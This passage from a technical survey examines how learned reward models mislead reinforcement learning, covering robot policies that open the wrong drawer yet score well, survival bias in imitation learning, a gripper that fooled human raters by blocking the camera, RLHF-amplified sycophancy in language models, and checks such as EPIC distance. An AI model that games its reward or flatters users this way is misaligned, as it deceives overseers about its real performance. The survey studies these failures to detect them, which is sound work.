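where r(τ) is the trajectory's reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every trajectory keeps its initial probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole trajectories. Written out, the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π₀) under π. Substituting r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, which is the formula for π* rearranged, turns it into

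β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

To see what happens to one kind of outcome, such as wrong-object failures, add up the new probabilities of all its trajectories. Under weak optimisation β is large, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The outcome's new share of episodes is then approximately

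new share = old share × [1 + (outcome's mean reward − overall mean reward)/β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

For the initial drawer policy, Robometer's mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all episodes. With β = 5, the success rate rises from 17.2% to about 17.2 × (1 + 0.32/5) = 18.3%, and the wrong-object failure rate rises from 14.1% to about 14.1 × (1 + 0.29/5) = 14.9%. Other failures fall from 68.8% to 66.8%. On average, Robometer correctly scored successes slightly above wrong-object failures, but it scored both far above the failures they replaced.

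The formula describes the drawer runs only approximately, because the training algorithm kept each update small instead of penalizing the total distance from the initial policy, and because training can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. The researchers tested the formula by choosing β so that the reweighted episodes had the same gain in Robometer reward as the trained policies. The formula then predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The test uses the reward gain measured after training, so it supports the explanation but couldn't have forecast the size of the effect.

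*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than answers that correct the user. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the initial model's rate of agreement, so the reweighting has little effect if the initial model almost never agrees with the false belief.

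### When success falls instead

Under strong optimisation, the exponential factor favours the highest rewards, so an outcome's mean reward matters less than its share of the highest rewards. If wrong-object failures earn most of those, they eventually replace successes too, and the true curve rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

A second drawer layout shows how this could happen. Its initial policy had already trained on both reward models. It succeeded in 23.0% of episodes, with a mean Robometer reward of 0.63, and failed on the wrong drawer in 16.6%, with a mean of 0.70. The overall mean of 0.34 implies about 0.13 for other failures. Suppose for simplicity that every episode earned exactly the mean for its outcome. The exponential formula then gives these shares:

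| β | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 74% | Below 1% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% | Below 1% |

The success rate nearly doubles while the policy still has ordinary failures to replace. Once none are left, the policy can gain more reward only by replacing successes with wrong-object failures.

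The actual training runs on this layout stayed in the early phase, with success up by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures up by 3.8. Success fell in a simpler experiment, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy. In one of two runs with the GRPO algorithm, successes dropped from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In the other, successes dropped from 10 to 4. Matching runs trained on the true reward reached 54 and 58 successes, so the task was achievable with those 24 sequences.

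### A check before training

The condition on mean rewards depends only on the initial policy, so it can be tested before any reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the initial policy on the test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Expect wrong-object failures to increase if their mean reward is higher than that of the episodes they compete with.

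This took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can supply the labels by watching the videos.

The last step requires knowing which outcomes the policy can substitute for one another. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other episode, so the comparison is with the overall mean. In the researchers' other task, the policy had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of which cube was there, so stacking the decoy was the direct alternative to stacking the target.

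The reward model Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. When the decoy, a cube of nearly the same red, was there, stacking it earned an average of 0.67, compared with 0.55 for the target. The check predicted more wrong-object stacks, and training on Robometer's scores raised them from 20% to 69% of episodes. Training on the true reward eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, training on Robometer's scores also eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success to 88%.

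The table lists all nine predictions. "First" and "second" give the position of the target cube, and the final column gives the rate of wrong-object failures before and after training.

| Task | Reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for competing episodes | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase* | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% to 26% |
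| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, second layout | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase* | 17% to 20% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% to 16% |
| Stacking, first, red decoy | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% to 69% |
| Stacking, second, red decoy | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% to 0% |
| Stacking, first, red and blue decoys | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% to 0% |
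| Stacking, first, red decoy | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% to 0% |

\* Made after training. The other seven predictions came before it.

All nine predictions were correct. This counts the rise from 14% to 16% as no increase, because training on the true reward produced the same change. But the studies overlap heavily, since four start from the same drawer policy and two use a reward that the researchers designed to pass the check.

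The prediction also depends heavily on the choice of competing episodes. The overall mean reward was 0.34 in the stacking study with the target second and 0.30 in the one with both decoys. Anyone comparing wrong-object stacks with those means would have wrongly predicted an increase in both studies. The researchers fixed their comparisons before training and had evidence that the policy chose by position. Someone using the check on a new task would need similar evidence about what the policy can exchange, which may be harder to get than the scores.

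The size of the difference doesn't predict the size of the increase either. Wrong-object failures rose as much under Robometer's recipe, where the difference was only 0.07, as under the ordinary Robometer reward, where it was 0.29. The rewards use different scales, so these differences aren't comparable. The check also gives no information about failures that the initial policy never produces.

### Removing the reward for moving other objects

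If the check predicts an increase, optimising less only partly helps. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures had already risen at the first checkpoint and kept rising as the policy moved further from its starting point. The researchers also tried subtracting the score for an instruction that named the upper drawer, but the resulting score ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

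Their repair changes the images instead of the reward model. After an episode, the simulator restores the scene at each of the eight frames, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the edited frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, that drawer now appears unmoved, so the episode receives little reward.

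The table calls this the re-rendered reward. On the drawer task, three training runs with it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost exactly the same as with the true reward. On the stacking task with the decoy in the favoured position, success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

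Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm was too strict. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, and training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects that the instruction names. It would be unsuitable for tasks where the robot has to move something unnamed, such as a lid covering the object it should pick up. It also removes the reward for disturbing other objects but doesn't penalize the robot for doing so. A robot that knocked over a glass while opening the right drawer would get the full reward, because the edited frames would show the glass upright.

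### What to plot beside the success rate

The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task was tested on a real robot. The main experiments included RoboReward-8B on only one drawer layout. The drawer policies were also weak, and most still failed in about 70% of episodes after training. A stronger policy would have fewer low-scoring failures to replace, so its average reward would be higher, and wrong-object failures might no longer score above that average. These experiments therefore don't show how common the problem is among capable robots.

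They do show that researchers need at least one other curve alongside the success rate. For the drawer task, it would show how often the robot opens the upper drawer, including in episodes that count as successes. Researchers should plot this as a share of all episodes, since a share of failures can rise just because other failures have become rarer. When the policy was trained on the true reward, wrong-object failures rose from 17% to about 23% of all failures, although their share of all episodes hardly changed.

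A control run on the true reward shows whether the extra failures are a side effect of learning the task, since a robot that gets better at pulling handles might open more wrong drawers under any reward. That explanation is unlikely here, because the robot trained on completion learned to open the middle drawer with hardly any increase in wrong-object failures. Over eight runs each, training on completion also raised success by 4.5 points more than training on Robometer did. This difference can't be seen from Robometer's success curve alone, which was rising.

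## When does the ground-truth metric itself mislead?

The success rate in the drawer task was accurate but incomplete. A ground-truth metric can also mislead by rising when the learned reward contains no information about the task, which makes a worthless reward look good. This happens most easily in tasks that end when the robot falls.

### Credit for staying upright

In Gymnasium's Humanoid, each upright step earns the robot 5 points. Suppose the robot instead trains on a learned reward that gives 1 point per step, whatever it does. An untrained robot that falls after 25 steps has a learned return of 25 and a true return of about 125, and it can raise its learned return only by falling later. If training succeeds, the learned return rises to 1,000 and the true return to about 5,000. The two curves agree almost perfectly, even though the learned reward doesn't distinguish walking from standing.

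According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the environment also returns the parts of its reward separately, so a researcher can plot forward movement without the survival points. A step lasts 0.015 seconds, so each metre forward is worth about 83 points. Ignoring the small penalties, a robot that never falls and has a return of 5,500 has walked only about 6 metres in 15 seconds.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports a case in Hopper where the discriminator was untrained and output 0.5 for every input, so the reward −ln(1 − D) was a constant 0.69 per step. The policy still reached a true return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A Hopper that stands still also earns about 1,000, so the policy may have learned only to stand still.

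### Survival bias and termination bias

Ending an episode has the same effect as giving the agent a reward of 0 on every later step. A learned reward that is always positive therefore encourages the agent to prolong the episode (survival bias), while one that is always negative encourages it to end the episode early (termination bias).

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* illustrates survival bias with a task that has a start, a halfway point and a goal. The expert reaches the goal in two steps, while the agent goes back to the start once before finishing. A discriminator fitted perfectly to these two routes outputs 0.5 for the step to the halfway point, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With the reward −ln(1 − D), these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If γ is 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the agent's route has 2.44. The discriminator correctly classifies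 the step back as the agent's, but the agent still gains by taking it because it can then earn the 0.69 again.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) considered a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and nothing for any other. They calculated that an agent earns more reward by looping forever than by finishing the task whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62, and the factors used in practice are nearly always higher. In their gridworlds, agents trained on the reward −ln(1 − D) ran until the time limit and almost never finished the task.

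The reward ln D is always negative, so it encourages the agent to end the episode quickly. Another common reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), can have either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour. For example, D = 0.1 gives a reward of −2.2. The agent may therefore learn to end episodes before it learns anything else.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks designed to expose these biases. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps, or end the episode by moving to a third state. Every state gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy keeps going in EarlyTerm+ and stops as soon as possible in EarlyTerm−.

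Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. A third did the reverse. Anyone who tested one of them on only one task could have concluded that it imitated the expert perfectly, or that it didn't work at all.

A preference-learning program's performance ranged from random to expert across runs. It compared clips of equal length, which always have the same total reward in these tasks, so the comparisons contained no information and the reward network kept its random initial values throughout training. Freire and colleagues note that these values could produce expert performance by chance.

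The same pattern appears in standard benchmarks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight ways of turning a discriminator's output, D, into a reward. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length, all eight gave normalised returns between 0.89 and 1.11, where 1 is roughly the expert's level. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where a fall ends the episode, −ln(1 − D) again matched the expert, but ln D and ln D − ln(1 − D) scored close to 0.

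Wang concludes that the positive logarithmic reward works well in typical control tasks, but the contrast with HalfCheetah suggests that much of its advantage comes from its sign. A positive sign isn't always enough. The reward exp(D), which never drops below 1, reached only 0.56 on Hopper and failed on Ant, perhaps because poor behaviour also earned a substantial reward.

### Fixed lengths, absorbing states and constant rewards

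The simplest remedy is to give every episode the same length. The imitation library's *Limitations on Horizon Length* strongly recommends this because an agent can otherwise solve CartPole or MountainCar by learning only the sign of the reward. By default, the library raises an error when someone tries to train an adversarial or preference-based method on a task with variable episode lengths. It allows an exception if the end of an episode reveals little about the reward, as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over, and the researchers disclose the exception.

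Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their robotics tasks for the same reason. When the standard tasks would have stopped, for instance because the robot fell, they let the episode continue and applied a penalty instead. The agent had to learn about this penalty from the comparisons.

Fixed episode lengths can slow training, since the agent may spend most of an episode on the floor. They also make returns harder to compare with published ones. In Humanoid before version 5, fallen robots keep the health bonus, so lying down for a fixed 1,000 steps earns about as much as standing.

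*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* keeps early endings but changes what they are worth. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. The discriminator learns a reward r for this state, as it does for any other. Entering the absorbing state is then worth

γr / (1 − γ)

With r = 0.69 and γ = 0.99, this is about 69. In the three-state task, going back and forth forever would earn only about 35. With absorbing states, a simulated robot arm quickly learned from human demonstrations to reach for blocks and push them together. With the reward −ln(1 − D) and no absorbing states, it failed completely despite 600 demonstrations.

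Absorbing states correct the bias, but the end of an episode still reveals information about the task. According to the documentation for imitation, absorbing states only let every algorithm exploit this information equally well. They can also fail when episodes end in several ways, because success and failure lead to the same absorbing state.

Jena and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds. They also trained agents on a constant reward of −0.69, which requires no demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes from three training runs.

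| Gridworld | What ends the episode | Constant −0.69 | ln D | Absorbing states | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching a goal behind a locked door | 25% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, only one of them correct | 38% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, even if the red one is still shut | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
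| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

In Empty, the perfect score for ln D is no evidence that the agent learned anything from the expert, because a constant reward did just as well. In GoToDoor, the difference between 93% and 38% is good evidence of learning from the expert. The agents with absorbing states did about as well there as they would have by picking a door at random, although the researchers tested their own variant of the method rather than the original.

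Jena and colleagues call ln D − ln(1 − D) a neutral reward, and it came first or joint first in all five gridworlds. But it scored close to 0 on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant in Wang's experiments, so it isn't neutral in every task. A more reliable precaution is a constant-reward baseline, which should include both a positive and a negative constant because either may happen to suit the task. A learned reward's true return is evidence that the reward encodes the goal only if it beats the better of the two constants.

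### A humanoid with misleading statistics

Equal episode lengths don't help if the metric ignores the part of the body that has gone wrong. Bora describes several faults of this kind in a simulated humanoid that learned to stand, walk and lift its legs over four stages of training. The preprint has a single author and uses hand-written rewards, one training seed and no physical robot. It can't show how common these faults are, but most have a simple mechanism that would work the same way with a learned reward.

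The fall rate was misleading in the case of the waist that jammed at its 45-degree limit. Bora had removed the penalty on waist movement, so the reward no longer depended directly on the waist angle, and any slight advantage from twisting in one direction could push the joint to its limit. The faulty policy had a logged reward of 27.4 and a fall rate of 2.8%, compared with 25.7 and 5.3% for the corrected policy. The rewards may not be comparable, because the correction probably changed the reward formula, but the fall rates alone would have favoured the faulty policy.

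In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and earns reward for matching it. Plotting each joint's average angle and range would also have revealed the fault, since the waist never moved.

An average can hide a fault even when it includes the affected joint. In a leg-lifting exercise, the training program made the target movement larger whenever the tracking error, averaged over joints and time, was below 0.25 radians. The logged error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, although the lifting hip missed its target by 1.03 radians, or 59 degrees. If one of ten joints is off by that much for 30% of the movement, it adds only

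0.3 × 1.03 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

to the average. If the other nine joints were perfect, this one would have to miss by more than 8 radians, which is over a full turn, before the average reached 0.25. The fall rate gave no warning either, because the robot kept both feet on the ground and never fell.

Bora's correction measures the largest error among the joints that the movement uses. It also requires the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for part of the swing and to reach a minimum height. Counting how often a policy fails the check is also useful. Here, the program enlarged the movement seven times, as fast as its rules allowed, and never held it back, so the check had no effect on training.

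Stricter checks can make the opposite mistake and reject good policies. Bora once required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but the target movement achieved only about 30% at half size, so a policy that copied it perfectly would have failed. Replaying the target movement on the robot, without any learned policy, is an easy way to find out which scores are possible.

Some target movements were impossible to follow. With one leg raised, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration did not produce a proper lift. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees reduced the offset to 2 centimetres. Tracking error measured against the original movement would have made any learned reward look bad.

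Scores that are nearly flat around their maximum also hide small errors. The exponential velocity score from the MAPL experiments is still 0.85 when a robot drifts at 0.2 metres per second after a command to stand still. Bora used the same formula as a reward, and the humanoid crept forward whenever it should have stood still. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

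### Noise and timing in the evaluation

During training, a policy usually adds random noise to its actions to try new behaviour, and this noise can produce what looks like a skill. In the leg-lifting exercise, the logged foot height was 61% to 69% of its target, but the robot did not lift its foot when the noise was switched off. The noise at the ankle was about 40 degrees, enough to tip the foot onto its toe and raise the foot's centre of mass while the foot still carried about half the robot's weight.

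Running more episodes would only have measured the effect of the noise more precisely. Bora recommends evaluating the policy without noise and counting foot height only while the contact force is below 1 newton. If the policy will also act with noise after training, its performance with noise is worth reporting separately.

Timing made one test of balance misleading. The program reset all the simulated robots together, let them walk for a fixed time and then pushed them, so they were all at the same point in their stride when the push came. A sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. The test also made the robot look much weaker on one side.

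Adding more robots would not have helped, since they would all have been in the same position. Bora instead pushed each robot at a random moment within a one-second window, which was longer than a full step cycle. The fall rate among walking robots then rose steadily with the strength of the push:

| Robots that fell | 0.5 m/s push | 1.0 m/s push | 1.5 m/s push | 2.0 m/s push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
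| While walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

The difference between the two sides also disappeared. With only 32 robots in each test, some of the smaller differences between push strengths could be due to chance, but the reversed ranking was clearly an artefact of timing. Researchers can still make the paired comparisons that Echevarrieta and colleagues used to reduce noise if they draw a set of random push times once and reuse it for every checkpoint.

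The same test had a mistake in its summary. The program reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, although the claim was about every direction. It therefore counted a push as survivable even though 38% of robots fell when pushed from other directions. It should have reported the result for the worst direction.

Comparisons between training stages can mislead for a similar reason. When a new stage began, the program did not restore the difficulty settings, and the average terrain level dropped from 5.6 to 3.5. The true return could have risen after the switch just because the terrain was easier. Testing every checkpoint under the same fixed conditions prevents this.

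### When people are the metric

People can judge tasks that nobody knows how to score with a formula, but only from what they can see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects, with a reward based on people's comparisons of video clips. The robot instead held its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw the scene from only one viewpoint (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026). The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. OpenAI says this solved the problem but gives no figures, so the case is best read as an anecdote.

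This kind of error affects both curves. The learned reward came from the evaluators' choices, so it gave the trick a high score. If the same people had rated the final policy from the same camera, they would have rated it highly, and no gap would have appeared between the curves. Replacing them with a vision-language model would not necessarily help, since some of the models Schroeder and colleagues tested made the same mistake when a gripper hid an object. A second camera, or the object's recorded height after the attempted lift, would have revealed the trick.

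Formulas, by contrast, can miss qualities that are obvious to a viewer. OpenAI also trained Hopper to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons. Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, but the resulting backflips looked less elegant than the ones learned from the comparisons. The policy trained on the formula would probably have scored higher on it, so using the formula as the ground-truth metric could have favoured the less elegant backflip.

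### Which metrics to pair

A second metric is most useful when it measures something that the main one ignores.

| Main metric | How it can mislead | What to plot beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Return with survival points | Standing still looks like progress | Distance travelled, and the returns of policies trained on constant rewards |
| Fall rate | A robot that avoids the task never falls | Whether the required movement or contact took place |
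| Average tracking error | One joint can be far off | The largest error and the range of motion of each joint |
| Height or distance threshold | Noise can reach it, or nothing can | Contact force with noise switched off, and the score of the target movement itself |
| Falls after a push | All pushes arrive at the same point in the stride | Results for random push times, and for the worst direction |
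| Success rate | Different kinds of failure look the same | The rate of each important failure over all episodes |
| Human rating | The camera hides the relevant part | A second view, or the recorded position of the object |

Two metrics can miss the same fault even if their formulas differ. Reward and fall rate both looked better with the humanoid's waist jammed at its limit, and distance walked might not have revealed the fault either. One way to choose an additional metric is to describe an unacceptable behaviour that would score well on the existing ones, then find a measurement that would change if it happened, such as the waist angle for a robot that walks with a twisted waist.

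## What can be checked without training a policy or without a ground truth?

Plotting learned return against a ground-truth metric requires both a trained policy and the metric. A researcher who knows the true reward function can compare it directly with the learned one, without training a policy. When the true reward is unknown, the check needs a substitute for it, such as a person or a second reward model.

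### EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which compares two reward functions in four steps:

1. Choose a set of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
2. Remove any potential-based shaping from both rewards, since shaping doesn't change the best policy.
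3. Calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the chosen transitions.
4. Convert the correlation into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, 0.5 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for a correlation of −1.

The second step replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

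where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 10. Every reward for leaving s then falls by 10, wherever the agent goes next. R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) both fall by 10, so the subtraction cancels the change. The term with s′ does the same for the next state's potential, and the last term removes constant offsets. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so two rewards that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0.

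Correlating the returns of whole episodes is simpler than EPIC but can fail when episodes start in different states, because shaping then shifts their returns by different amounts. In a task where a point moves along a line, this method gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56, while EPIC gave them a distance of less than 0.001.

EPIC can also detect errors that a training run would miss. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on this reward goes to A, so the error doesn't show unless A is out of reach. EPIC is also faster than training policies. Gleave and colleagues made 25 rough comparisons in 17 seconds and estimated that training the policies would take about four hours.

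### EPIC in PointMaze

In PointMaze, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between the true reward and each of several other rewards, using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a policy that switched between the two. They then trained new policies on each reward with nine seeds, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. Two of the rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which extracts a reward from a discriminator.

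| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
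| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small EPIC distance from the true reward went with a high true return, even in the maze with the moved wall. The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards had reached about −5, so judging the rewards by those policies alone would have made them look excellent. EPIC revealed the problem without requiring new policies to be trained.

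The Mirage reward was designed to defeat the test. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the agent, on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The expert almost never goes near that spot, so the distance over expert transitions was close to 0, yet policies trained on Mirage failed. The distance revealed the error only when computed over transitions from the mixture, which often got around the wall and then wandered.

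A theorem in the same paper limits how much true return a policy can lose by being optimal for the learned reward instead of the true one:

lost return ≤ 16K × size of the true reward × distance / (1 − γ)

K is large if an optimal policy makes some transition much more often than it appears in the chosen set. The limit is loose even when K and the distance are small. With K = 1, γ = 0.99 and a reward of size 1, a distance of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 80, while earning 1 on every step forever gives a discounted return of 100. For Mirage and the expert's transitions, K would be enormous, so the theorem allows almost any loss.

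### Using human labels as the true reward

Rocamonde and colleagues had no true reward for their kneeling humanoid, so they computed EPIC distance from human labels. They took the training run with the highest CLIP reward under the largest CLIP model and collected images from all its checkpoints. One author labelled each image 1 if the robot was kneeling and 0 if it wasn't. A reward that depends only on the state reached needs no correction for shaping beyond subtracting its average, so the distance depends only on the correlation between CLIP's rewards and the labels:

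ρ = (σ_label / σ_CLIP) × (mean CLIP reward for kneeling − mean CLIP reward for the rest)

Here σ is the standard deviation over all the images, so the distance depends on what fraction of them show the robot kneeling. Suppose CLIP's reward averages 0.04 higher for kneeling images than for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. The distance is then 0.38 if half the images show kneeling and 0.55 if 5% do, even though the reward model is the same.

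This test compared CLIP models of several sizes, but all the images came from policies trained on the largest one. If a smaller model had a weakness that a policy trained on it would exploit, these images might not have revealed it. That could be one reason the distance improved smoothly with model size while the success rate stayed at 0% for the three smaller models.

### Recent uses of EPIC and rank correlation

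*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo et al., 2025) introduces REDS, a reward model with EPIC distance as part of its training loss. REDS learns from demonstrations in which every frame is labeled with the current subtask, such as reaching for a door handle. On unseen recordings of four Meta-World tasks, its EPIC distance from the benchmark's hand-written reward was 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for three other methods.

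On the Push task, REDS had a distance of 0.54 from the hand-written reward, which means a correlation of only 0.42. Yet agents trained on REDS did better at Push than agents trained on the hand-written reward. A large distance can therefore reflect a reference reward that is hard to learn from. In a furniture-assembly task, REDS had a distance of only 0.07, but the reference was the same kind of subtask label that REDS was trained on.

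*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) used EPIC to check whether fine-tuning improved a vision-language reward. The fine-tuning exploits regularities in the task. For example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left should earn the same reward as one leaning 15 degrees to the right. The EPIC distance from the true reward fell from 0.43 to 0.28 in CartPole and from 0.34 to 0.31 in a reaching task for a robot arm, and policies also learned faster. The fine-tuning used no true rewards, but the researchers had already pretrained the models on them, so an ordinary vision-language model might not reach distances this low.

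Rank correlation is a common alternative. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learned a separate reward for each of two scripted teachers with conflicting priorities, such as speed and low effort. Their main measure was Spearman correlation across individual states. They reasoned that preferences determine a reward only up to changes that preserve its order. That reasoning doesn't extend to behaviour, because a change that preserves the order of states can still reverse the order of total rewards. Suppose one behaviour earns 3 and then 3, and another earns 5 and then 0. The first has the higher total, 6 against 5. Squaring every reward keeps the states in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the totals become 18 and 25, and the second behaviour now ranks higher.

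Adikari and colleagues therefore also compared the rankings of whole trajectories, and the two measures disagreed. On a version of Hopper, LEMUR's rewards scored 0.95 over states and 0.86 over trajectories, while the rewards of a rival method, FPbRL, scored 0.65 and 0.93. Choosing between the methods by trajectory ranking would have favored FPbRL, whose policy made no progress on the task. FPbRL's reward may not be the cause, since the method also combines the teachers' preferences by a fixed fairness rule and uses a different learning algorithm.

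Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, found a similar disagreement between two tests. In the first, reward models had to pick which of two moments from random or poor episodes had the higher true reward. The second measured the correlation between predicted reward and frame order in expert episodes. On a door-opening task that the models had not trained on, one model got 65% of the pairs right, but its correlation with frame order was only 0.07. They warn that ordering pairs correctly doesn't necessarily mean a reward can guide an agent. They trained no policies, so it's unclear which test better predicts how useful a reward is for training.

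### Why a small average error can still produce a bad policy

All these measures average over states or episodes chosen in advance, but training moves the policy towards behaviour that gets a high learned reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the consequences in terms of regret, the true return a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

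Suppose a delivery robot can take the road or cut through a flower bed. The road makes up 99.9% of the test data and has a true reward and a learned reward of 1. The flower bed makes up 0.1% and has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 2. The average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, which looks negligible. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always takes the flower bed and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1. A larger test set of the same kind would only measure the 0.002 more precisely.

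A small enough error does rule this out. The flower bed can overtake the road only if the errors on the two routes add up to at least 1, which makes the average error at least 0.001. But if the flower bed made up a millionth of the data, the average error would have to be below a millionth to rule out the failure. Fluri and colleagues proved that, in general, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

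They also showed that similar problems persist when training penalises moving away from the initial policy. Suppose the robot starts with the same 0.1% chance of taking the flower bed. The exponential formula used for the drawer task gives these results for different penalty weights β:

| β | Share of trips through the flower bed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

A strong penalty prevents the failure here, but the average error of 0.002 gives no hint of how strong the penalty has to be.

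For language models too, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward model's scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies optimised against it. The tests that better predicted the degree of overoptimisation compared many right and wrong answers rather than a single pair, took the answers from a variety of models, and kept right and wrong answers similar in everything except correctness. This similarity prevents a reward model from scoring well just because it prefers a particular style, for example.

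However, the test designs that predicted overoptimisation most closely were worse at predicting some measures of downstream performance. Kim, Kang and colleagues therefore recommend using overoptimisation as a tool for designing tests rather than as the goal. A good test score can help researchers decide which reward models are worth training a policy on, but it can't replace the curves from the training run.

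### Showing a person imagined behaviour

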